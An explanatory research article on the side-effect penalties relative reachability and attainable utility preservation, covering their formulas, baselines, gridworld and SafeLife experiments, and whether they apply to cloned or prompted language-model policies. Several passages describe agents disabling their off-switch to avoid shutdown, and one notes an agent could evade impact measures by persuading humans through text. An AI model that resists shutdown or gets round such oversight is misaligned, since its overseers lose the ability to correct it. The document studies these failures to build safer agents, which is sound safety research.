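# Applying relative reachability and attainable utility preservation to policies without a clear goal

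## Impact penalties and the policies they were not designed for

An impact penalty lowers an AI system's reward according to how much the system's actions change its environment. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) are two such penalties, and both measure change in terms of options. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become to reach other states of the environment. AUP measures how much the best achievable score has changed on a set of other, often random, objectives. Researchers developed both in 2018 and 2019 for reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect a reward that someone has specified.

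Many systems now in use were built only partly that way, or not at all. A robot may copy recorded human movements, and a language model may receive its task as a sentence in a prompt. Whether the penalties still make sense for such systems depends on how the penalties work.

### A robot, a room and a vase

Suppose a robot has to cross a room to a door, and a vase stands on the straight line between them. The standard mathematical model of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of *states*, each of which fully describes the situation. Here, a state specifies which floor tile the robot occupies and whether the vase is whole. The model also has a set of *actions*. The robot can step in one of four directions or do nothing for one time step (the *no-op*). A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" means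 that these probabilities depend on nothing else, including how the robot reached its tile.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Examples include always stepping towards the door, stepping at random, and following a table of what a hotel porter did in the same room. The definition does not require a policy to be good at anything or to have a purpose.

The *reward function* puts a number on each action in each state: say 1 for reaching the door and 0 for everything else. Designers usually add a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through the case γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. (One way to read that γ is as a 1% chance, at every step, that the whole business ends there.)

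The *value* of a state under a policy π is the discounted reward that the policy can expect to collect from that state onwards:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

If the straight line takes 15 steps, the best possible policy has a value of 0.86 at the start. A robot that takes 40 steps has a value of 0.67 from the same tile. The first figure is the *optimal value*, and the second is the robot's *on-policy value*. Both penalties, as originally defined, use optimal values. The two values are equal for an agent that reliably maximises whatever reward it next receives, but they may differ greatly for a robot that copies a porter.

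Suppose the straight route goes through the vase and takes 15 steps, while the route around it takes 17. The reward function assigns 0.86 to the straight route and 0.84 to the longer one, regardless of what happens to the vase. A policy that maximises this reward breaks the vase, however valuable it is, for a gain of less than 0.02.

### Why a penalty and not a list

This is the side-effects problem, and most later work uses the formulation in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In that paper's example, a robot carrying a box across a room might break a vase. Amodei, Olah and colleagues noted that a designer who anticipates this can easily add a negative reward for breaking the vase. But the robot could also short out electrical sockets or dent walls, and nobody can list every such side effect.

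They had two further reasons to look for a general remedy. Unplanned changes are likely to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly to their liking. The damage is also similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so a remedy that worked for one task might transfer to others.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, reached a similar conclusion by considering very powerful systems, which could carry out even an instruction like "filter spam" by shutting down the internet. Adding safety clauses to the goal does not work well, since each new power requires another clause. They proposed that the system maximise its task score minus a scaled penalty for making the world differ from one in which nobody had ever switched it on. To measure the difference, they suggested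 using millions or billions of different variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, so that any sweeping change would disturb some of them. Later work kept the general form of this formula, although nobody could implement the proposal as written.

In the same year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small test environments, including one that turned the vase example into a test a program could pass or fail. In it, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest path to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer path leaves it where the agent can still move it.

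*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of making an omelette to explain why one might penalize irreversible changes rather than forbid them. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs, but a penalty lets it break them if the reward is large enough. In the room above, a penalty of 0.05 for breaking the vase is enough to send the robot round it, provided the detour itself incurs no penalty, because the short cut gains less than 0.02. The same penalty for breaking eggs would not stop an agent that gets a reward of 1 for the omelette. The penalty weight λ (β or μ in some papers) determines how much reward is needed to outweigh a given impact.

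Krakovna and colleagues also separated two design choices that earlier work had combined: the baseline with which to compare the present state, and the deviation measure that turns the difference into a number. Penalties that depend only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline are the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Their own deviation measure, relative reachability, was designed to fix this.

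Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced AUP in *Conservative Agency* (2019) and gave a different account of what the penalty is for. They treated writing a reward as a game over several rounds, in which the agent optimises a reward, the designers see what went wrong and correct it, and the agent optimises the corrected version. Correction is futile if the agent has already destroyed the equipment that the corrected task needs, so the agent should keep its ability to pursue the right reward. Because nobody yet knows what that reward is, they proposed approximating this by having the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary rewards, which could be random. In their small grid environments, as few as five auxiliary rewards were enough to steer the agent away from side effects, which suggests that the abilities to achieve quite different things tend to rise and fall together.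 It is unclear how far that holds outside a grid of a few dozen squares.

### Four ways to come by a policy

In each of these proposals, the agent tries, more or less successfully, to maximize its reward, but some policies are produced in other ways.

An **exact maximiser** computes the best policy for its reward. Exact maximisers exist in small worlds. For example, several of the agents that Turner and colleagues tested planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. They are the simplest case for an impact penalty, because one can work out on paper how changing the reward changes the behaviour.

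A **policy trained by reinforcement learning** gets there, or nearly there, by practice. One of the AUP agents in the same experiments learned over 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000, and kept a table with an estimate for every state and action. In larger environments the table would be too big, so a neural network has to approximate it. Training selects such a policy for the reward it collects during training, which does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward in a new environment. Turner said on the podcast AXRP that penalising impact does not address this problem. By then he also doubted that maximising an objective was the right way to think about the properties people want from advanced AI.

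An **imitation-learned policy**, at least in its plain version, has no reward to maximise. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the aim as approximating an expert's policy from recorded behaviour, and note that the reward signal is often unavailable or unused. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to train the policy to match the expert's recorded action in each situation.

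In the porter example, the copy will probably walk round the vase if the porter always did, even though its training included no reward or penalty for what happens to the vase. If he clipped it now and then, the copy may well do the same. If a small error takes the copy to a tile where the porter never stood, it has no example to follow, and further errors tend to pile up, which can break the vase without advancing any goal.

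Some methods related to behavioural cloning do use a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, and an ordinary learning algorithm can then maximise it. Adversarial imitation trains a second network to distinguish the imitating policy from the expert, and rewards the policy when the network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Behavioural cloning has no reward, which makes it the harder and more interesting case for impact penalties.

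A **prompted language model** also fits the definition of a policy. *How Can LLM Guide RL?* (2024) writes it as one: the model takes in the history of observations and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) has a concrete example in WebShop, an online-shopping environment. The observation is the current web page together with the instruction, and the action is a piece of text that runs a search or clicks the button to buy. The model sees the page and not the whole state of the world behind it, which makes this a *partially observable* Markov decision process. (A model can take other parts as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes set-ups in which it improves a policy or stands in for the environment.)

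Such a model may be optimised for different things at different stages of training. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the first stage, pre-training on text from the web, as behaviour cloning. Developers then commonly fine-tune the model on human-written demonstrations. After that they may apply reinforcement learning, either for single responses that people prefer or for whole tasks with many steps and tools. A language-model policy can therefore be partly an imitator and partly a reward-seeker, and it is hard to tell from outside how much it is of each. None of the rewards used in training need match the current task. A user who types "buy me a kettle" leaves out as much as the designer who set a reward of 1 for reaching the door, but nobody has turned the user's request into a numerical reward.

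Zhang and colleagues also distinguish text actions, which they treat as leaving the environment unchanged, from tool actions, which can change it. This simplifies the mathematics but underestimates the effects of text. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that an agent could get around some impact measures by convincing a human to do its bidding, and an agent can do that using only text.

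Work on language-model agents has partly gone back to lists. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly dealt with side effects during evaluation, for instance by emulating tools so that risky actions can do no damage. The Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools, lets tool providers label a tool read-only or destructive, though its specification treats the labels as hints. These labels are useful, but someone has to think of each one beforehand, which is the problem Amodei and colleagues started from.

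### Three questions in one

Whether an impact penalty "applies" to the porter's copy or to a shopping agent is three questions, which can have different answers.

A policy's lack of a clear goal does not obviously prevent the penalty from being defined. Turner and colleagues attach their penalty to a state and an action, and a step into the vase is the same action whether the agent copied it or calculated it. Computing the penalty does require a set of states or auxiliary rewards, a way of knowing what each action leads to, and a no-op. The room has all of these, but the shopping agent comes with none of them ready-made. Even doing nothing needs interpretation. Naiff and Goel offer an empty string as one candidate, and elsewhere they read ChatGPT's reply that it is not designed for a certain conversation as another.

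The larger problem with a missing goal may be that the penalty no longer measures what it was meant to measure. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) consider only side effects that would remain even if an oracle supplied an optimal policy for the given reward. They set aside damage that comes from the learning algorithm. By that definition, the porter's copy has no side effects because there is no given reward, even though the vase is broken. A looser definition, a change that the task did not call for, still works as long as somebody can say what the task was.

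The reason for preserving abilities also needs to be reconsidered. In the game that Turner and colleagues describe, the agent's options are worth keeping because the agent will use them once it receives a better reward. A behavioural clone will not receive one. Its options may still matter to the people around it, but that is a different justification and may require a different calculation.

An impact penalty can change what an exact maximiser does, because the maximiser optimises its reward minus the penalty. A cloned policy that has finished training has no reward to subtract the penalty from, so the penalty only measures impact until someone uses it to retrain the policy, choose a different one, or block some of its actions.

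*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) provides evidence that language-model agents can respond to a penalty. In its experiment, agents did each other favours that could harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in the cases set up as traps. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. By contrast, the results suggest that feedback from an automatic check that reports downstream errors can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. The experimenters had named the penalised harm in advance, so the result does not show whether a general measure such as relative reachability would have done as well.

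## Calculating the two penalties

Relative reachability and AUP have the same outer form. After each action, the agent receives its primary reward minus a weighted penalty:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the action led to, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, and $d$ is the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues varied the baseline and the deviation measure separately to find out which one causes each kind of bad behaviour. They used a small gridworld for each kind.

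### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the room as it was when somebody switched the robot on. It takes no computation and works well if only the robot changes things. In most places, things also change by themselves, so the robot is penalized for changes it did not cause and can avoid the penalty by preventing them.

The gridworld for this problem is called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, towards a hungry person who eats it at the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it walks across the belt and knocks the dish off. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so under the starting-state baseline the agent receives a penalty for the meal unless it removes the dish first. Krakovna and colleagues call removing the dish to avoid this penalty *interference*.

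The *inaction baseline* is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal no longer counts against the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version of this baseline in which nobody ever switched the system on. Krakovna and colleagues use a more practical version, in which the agent is present but takes the no-op at every step.

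This baseline creates a different problem, which occurs in a gridworld called Vase. Here the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so once the agent saves it, the world differs from the baseline at every later step, and the agent may be penalized each time. The agent can avoid further penalties by *offsetting* its action, which here means putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

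Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. It compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. With this baseline, saving the vase incurs at most one penalty, on the same step as the reward. Leaving the vase alone afterwards incurs no penalty because doing nothing is the baseline, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

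They also point out that each baseline assumes a different reason why the world is conveniently arranged. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way at that moment will arrange it well. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does, which seems the most realistic assumption for a machine that works among people.

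But a stepwise comparison is only as good as the no-op. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The crash would have spilled the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent pays nothing for spilling it. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, use a similar car to make a more worrying point: the agent may conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel. A default such as "follow the road" would fix both cases, but it is hard to define such a default without knowing the task. (With a language model, it is not even obvious what doing nothing would be.)

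### Effects that arrive late

Suppose the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, and the vase falls off the end two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, the stepwise baseline already includes a vase on the belt, so the agent receives no penalty for the breakage.

The remedy is to simulate. From the current state and from the baseline state, one works out what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, and compares the two futures. These simulations are *inaction rollouts*. Krakovna and colleagues combine all the future steps into one *rollout value*:

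$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\!\left(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\right)$$

Here $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops, and $V_x$ measures some ability $x$, such as how easily the agent can reach a particular state. If an ability disappears after two steps in one rollout but not the other, the loss has weight γ². When γ = 0.99, this weight is about 0.98, so nearly the whole penalty falls on the action that put the vase on the belt.

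Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step. This is easier to compute, but it misses anything that happens afterwards. Either way, the calculation requires a model of the environment that can predict what happens when the agent does nothing. In a gridworld, the program that runs the environment can serve as that model, but few other environments come with one.

### From reachability to relative reachability

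The *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. If the quickest route takes exactly 10 steps and $\gamma_r$ = 0.99, reachability is 0.90. If there is no route, it is 0. Setting $\gamma_r$ = 1 removes the discount, so that reachability becomes the probability of ever arriving under the best possible policy.

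The obvious deviation measure is *unreachability*, 1 − R(current state; baseline state), which measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, however small. In the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, even the safer push, to the right, is irreversible in this sense, because the agent can push the box back only by ending up on the other side of it, which doesn't restore the exact earlier state. Pushing the box right and pushing it into the corner therefore both incur a penalty of 1, so the agent takes the shorter path, which puts the box in the corner.

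Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline state:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big\{0,\; R(s'_t; z_i) - R(s_t; z_i)\big\}$$

The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over the $n$ states $z_i$ in the environment. The loss for each state is its reachability from the baseline minus its reachability from the current state, or zero if that difference is negative. Wedging the box in the corner makes every state in which the box is somewhere else unreachable, so it receives a higher penalty than pushing the box to the right.

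Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which an agent can break either of two vases. The four possible states are: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With $\gamma_r$ = 1, all four are reachable while both vases are whole. After the agent breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, so the relative reachability penalty, measured against the undamaged room, is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, only one state remains reachable and the penalty is 0.75. The unreachability penalty is 1 in either case.

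In a room with more vases, each breakage halves the number of states that the agent can still reach, so the first broken vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25, and the third adds 0.125. The tenth adds less than 0.001. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred, but barely distinguishes ten from a hundred, because it counts possible states of the room without accounting for how much each object is worth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, which would help if somebody could supply that feedback.

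Comparing states one at a time also prevents gains from cancelling losses. *Empowerment*, an older quantity from information theory, measures an agent's overall control over its future. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment might stay the same, but relative reachability would count the loss of access to every state that contains the sushi.

Calculating relative reachability exactly takes a lot of computation because it requires the reachability of every state from every other state. Twenty vases, each whole or broken, give about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact form is impractical outside gridworlds and propose using a set of representative states. They also define a version that, when the agent can't reach a state exactly, gives credit for reaching a similar one.

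### Attainable utility and its scale

AUP uses auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$ where relative reachability uses states. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the highest expected total of that reward for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and afterwards does whatever is best for $R_i$. The penalty adds up how much each total differs from what it would be after the no-op, written ∅:

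$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The stepwise inaction baseline is already in this formula, as the term with ∅. The size of the result is arbitrary, however, since doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty without changing anything in the room. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total that the agent could attain after doing nothing, which requires auxiliary rewards that make this total positive:

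$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \qquad\quad R_{\text{AUP}} = R - \lambda\cdot\frac{\text{PENALTY}}{\text{SCALE}}$$

They also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot is one tile away from the vase. One auxiliary reward is for being near the window, and another is for every step on which the vase is whole. The robot could still collect totals of 10 and 5 after doing nothing, but only 9.8 and 0 after stepping into the vase. PENALTY is therefore 0.2 + 5 = 5.2, and SCALE is 15. With λ = 0.67, the weight that Turner and colleagues used by default, the scaled penalty for the step is 0.23. The short cut adds less than 0.02 to the robot's reward, so the robot goes round the vase.

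An ordinary step that changes only the first total, again by 0.2, receives a penalty of 0.009. The penalty is small here, but it grows when γ is low because the auxiliary totals then depend mostly on what is close to the robot. In the experiments, low values of γ substantially increased the penalty for moving around.

SCALE also makes λ easier to interpret. In most of the paper's gridworlds, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. The agent can't collect any auxiliary reward after that, so the attainable totals all drop to zero, PENALTY equals SCALE, and the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes. "Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" suggests that a designer could start with a large λ and reduce it until the agent does something useful. The paper loosely interprets λ as how wrong the designer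 thinks the primary reward might be.

The totals in these formulas measure what the agent itself could achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the related future-task method both protect the agent's own options.

Krakovna and colleagues showed that relative reachability and attainable utility are two cases of one formula, which they call a *value-difference measure*:

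$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

For relative reachability, $x$ ranges over states, $V_x$ is the reachability of state $x$, each weight $w_x$ is one divided by the number of states, and $f$ keeps losses and sets gains to zero. For attainable utility, $x$ ranges over auxiliary reward functions, $V_x$ is the highest attainable total reward under function $x$, each weight is one divided by the number of reward functions, and $f$ takes the absolute value. The attainable utility penalty becomes the relative reachability penalty if it counts only losses and uses one reward function per state, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state, at most once per episode. With the stepwise baseline, the rollout value $RV_x$ replaces $V_x$.

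### Counting losses or counting all changes

In relative reachability, $f$ originally penalised only losses. This seems natural, because an agent that becomes more capable of doing the right thing has done no harm.

Turner and colleagues argue against this with the case of an agent that is about to be switched off unless it acts. If it does nothing, it will be unable to achieve anything, so all the attainable totals in the baseline are close to zero. If it disables the switch or hides in the factory, its attainable totals are much higher than in the baseline. A penalty on all changes would be large in that case, but a penalty on losses would not count the increase. With only a penalty on losses, an agent that earns its reward only while it is switched on would have a reason to avoid correction.

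The absolute value also penalises improvements, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can make it harder for the agent to bring about desirable changes.

It does not solve the shutdown problem on its own, either. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and the only auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step the agent remains on. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, and $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ is calculated as if it will then do whatever is best for the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues calculate that disabling the switch immediately therefore incurs a penalty of only 1. Comparing it with an actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their default γ of 0.996. So the agent needs inaction rollouts here as well, so that the comparison includes the shutdown.

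### The gridworld experiments of 2018 to 2020

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. The agent used *tabular Q-learning*, which corrects a table of estimated values after each step. Each run had 10,000 episodes. The share of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 9,000 episodes and stayed at zero for the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled the scores so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the unsafe one.

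For each penalty in each gridworld, they tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance. The performance score, which the agent could not observe, counted the side effect. The results therefore show how well each penalty can work with a well-chosen weight. A designer who had not thought of the vase would have to find that weight without such a score.

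In Sushi, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, since it had no particular reason to touch the sushi. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility lowered the score to 0, because the agent took the sushi off the belt. Unreachability passed only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect behaviour. Every penalty with the inaction or stepwise baseline came close to the best score.

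In Vase, the inaction baseline led to offsetting under some penalties. Discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability both scored 0 because the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back. Undiscounted versions that counted only losses avoided this. They did not penalize taking the vase off the belt, which is reversible, so the agent had nothing to offset. Discounted attainable utility that counted only losses sometimes avoided offsetting too, which the experimenters attributed to learning that had not converged. With the stepwise baseline, the agent saved the vase without offsetting under all the penalties.

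In Box, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored near 1 with every baseline. Across the three gridworlds, relative reachability and attainable utility did best with the stepwise inaction baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability did equally well with the inaction baseline when it counted only losses.

Turner and colleagues ran a different kind of test. They took AUP and changed one design choice at a time, in five gridworlds:

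- In Options, the agent can wedge a crate in a corner.
- In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it can disable its off-switch.
- In Offset, it can rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt.
- In Interference, it can block a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The primary reward was 1, and the experimenters recorded a hidden penalty of 2 for the side effect. Each trial used 30 random auxiliary reward functions by default, although five were enough in Options.

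| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning with a model | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, learned without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
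| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The variants differed most in the Correction gridworld, where the agent can't both reach the goal and leave the off-switch alone. The best outcome is for it to accept shutdown and fail its task. The version that counted only losses disabled the switch, as the argument about shutdown predicts. The version that learned without a model also disabled it, because it could not compute rollouts and compared only one step ahead.

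The table does not compare AUP and relative reachability on equal terms, because the relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected that it would pass all five tests with their baseline and absolute differences. Turner (2022) repeats the claim more firmly in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, but infers it from the other variants' results and gives no separate experiment. The two penalties probably differ less in these small worlds than their names suggest. AUP's practical advantage is that it needs one learned value function per auxiliary reward instead of a reachability for every pair of states.

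The two sets of experiments appear to conflict on one point. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the off-switch alone under every penalty with the starting-state baseline, while Turner and colleagues found that an AUP agent with that baseline disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues tuned λ for each gridworld. Turner and colleagues used 0.67, and report that their agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. The different results may therefore be due to λ, although the two groups also scaled their rewards and penalties differently.

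### SafeLife in 2020

These gridworlds had at most a few dozen states and one side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, every cell on a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. SafeLife's agent moves through the grid, creating or removing cells for points. Nearby green patterns earn it nothing and fall apart easily. Some levels also have "spawners", which produce new living cells at random.

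Wainwright and Eckersley point out that reachability is a poor fit for a world with spawners, because almost every state the agent visits is unique. Scoring the damage also takes care, since the grid can change without any interference. They sample 1,000 successive states after the agent has finished, and another 1,000 from a copy of the world in which it never acted. They then average each set and calculate how far the cells in the first average would have to move to produce the second. They say this score is for testing only, since an agent trained on it would learn to do well on the test itself.

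Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They could not draw a random reward for every state, as in the gridworlds, because SafeLife has billions of states and no network could have learned the resulting values in a reasonable time. Their procedure had several stages:

1. An agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
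2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, learned to reduce each of these pictures to a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
3. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action.
4. The agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on the primary reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

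The formula also differed slightly in that it divided by the number of auxiliary rewards and had no SCALE term. The comparison agent trained with the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on the primary reward alone.

AUP's performance relative to plain PPO varied by task. In the easiest pattern-creation task, AUP caused 27.8% of PPO's side effects after five million steps. In a separate comparison of settings on the same task, AUP with the same default settings caused just over half of PPO's side effects and earned 98% of its reward. When the task was to remove cells, AUP caused about three quarters of PPO's side effects. With more green patterns on the board, it caused 63% and earned less reward than PPO. It did best relative to PPO with random spawners, where it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward.

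For comparison, one agent received a much cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its initial state. On the removal task and on the board with more green patterns, it caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. This is unsurprising, because nothing on those boards changed unless the agent disturbed it, so the penalty was close to the experimenters' measure of side effects. When they added spawners, this agent wandered about and usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage is therefore clearest in a changing world, where the starting-state baseline performs worst.

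Turner and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why AUP should give reversible actions only small penalties. If the agent can get from one state to another and back with certainty, in at most $k$ steps each way, then the highest attainable total of any reward between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With SafeLife's γ of 0.97, that is 1 for a single step and about 9 for ten steps, while the largest possible difference is about 33. Under AUP, an agent can move a crate and put it back later with little penalty, whereas the crude penalty applies for as long as the crate is out of place.

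Two findings fit the theory less well. In the gridworlds, using more auxiliary rewards had led to fewer side effects. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well but four or eight worked badly, which surprised the experimenters. They also found that auxiliary rewards built from a less compressed picture were harder to learn, so poor value estimates may be part of the explanation, since the formula uses the best attainable total and the agent has only a network's estimate of it.

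AUP also learned faster than PPO once the penalty came into effect. The experimenters suspect that the penalty may have guided learning in a way unrelated to preserving options. If so, part of the improvement in reward might not carry over to other environments. In the main comparison, they scored the agents on the same levels used for training. When every episode used a new level, side effects tended to increase, though AUP still caused fewer than PPO in every configuration they tried.

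In both the gridworlds and SafeLife, every penalised agent had trained on the penalised reward or used it to plan. The improvements are therefore evidence of how the penalties affect an agent that optimises the penalised reward. The experiments did not test whether the size of a penalty predicts the damage done by a policy trained without it.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the AUP experiment on SafeLife, so the figures for a single learned auxiliary reward still rest on one group's work from 2020. Other researchers have used the benchmark for different purposes. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trained a separate safety agent on SafeLife's side-effect signal, in the hope that it would generalise to other tasks. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) examined how SafeLife measures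 side effects and what tends to accompany larger ones.

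## Finding where an objective enters the calculation

A behavioural clone has no primary reward, so the penalised reward, $r - \lambda d$, loses its first term. Whether the rest of the formula still works depends on where else it relies on somebody's objective.

### The penalty term

The deviation measure $d$ depends on the environment's transitions, the chosen states or auxiliary reward functions, a discount factor and the baseline. AUP's SCALE depends on the same things, and neither depends on the primary reward. If the designer changed the robot's task from reaching the door to reaching the window, the penalty for stepping into the vase from a given tile would stay the same.

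*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) starts from a *rewardless* Markov decision process, which has states, actions, transitions and a discount factor. It then adds a reward for the task and a set of auxiliary rewards. The bound from the SafeLife work, which keeps the penalty for reversible actions small, also needs no task reward. Turner and colleagues proved it for a rewardless process, so it holds for a clone's steps as well as a trained agent's.

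The policy does affect the stepwise inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues construct it by following the agent's policy up to the last step and then substituting a no-op. This uses only the policy's actions, so the reasons behind them make no difference.

A later variant of AUP is an exception because it uses the primary reward as its only auxiliary reward, to stop an agent from becoming much better at pursuing its own goal. That penalty can't be calculated for a policy without a primary reward.

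### The penalty weight

λ converts impact into units of primary reward. Turner and colleagues prove that if a designer multiplies the primary reward by ten, multiplying λ by ten as well leaves the best policy unchanged. A clone has no reward in any units, so no value of λ is right or wrong for it.

Minimising the penalty alone does not produce useful behaviour. With the stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, the lowest possible. In SafeLife, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the AUP agent more conservative, and at still higher values it stopped moving entirely. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training on the penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, reduced task success to zero for every random seed. Its penalties were for checkable faults along the way rather than for lost options, but a policy can avoid either kind by doing nothing useful.

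A low penalty therefore doesn't show that a policy performs well. A robot that stands at the start all day has no impact under this measure, but it delivers nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws this distinction for the whole side-effects literature, in which the baseline is used to measure impact, not to judge performance.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids the need for λ by ranking several objectives in strict order, with an AUP-style penalty above the ordinary task. The agent pursues the task only as far as the higher-ranked objectives allow, so nobody has to decide how much reward would justify a given impact. But the lowest-ranked objective is still a task utility, which the clone lacks.

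### Incentives and measurement errors

The warnings about interference and offsetting concern what an agent would do to maximise its penalised reward. In Sushi, for example, the agent takes the dish off the belt because doing so raises that reward.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a definition. It sets the task reward to zero, leaving only an auxiliary reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. A policy's *no-reward value* is the discounted total of that auxiliary reward. An interference incentive exists if some policy has a higher no-reward value than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

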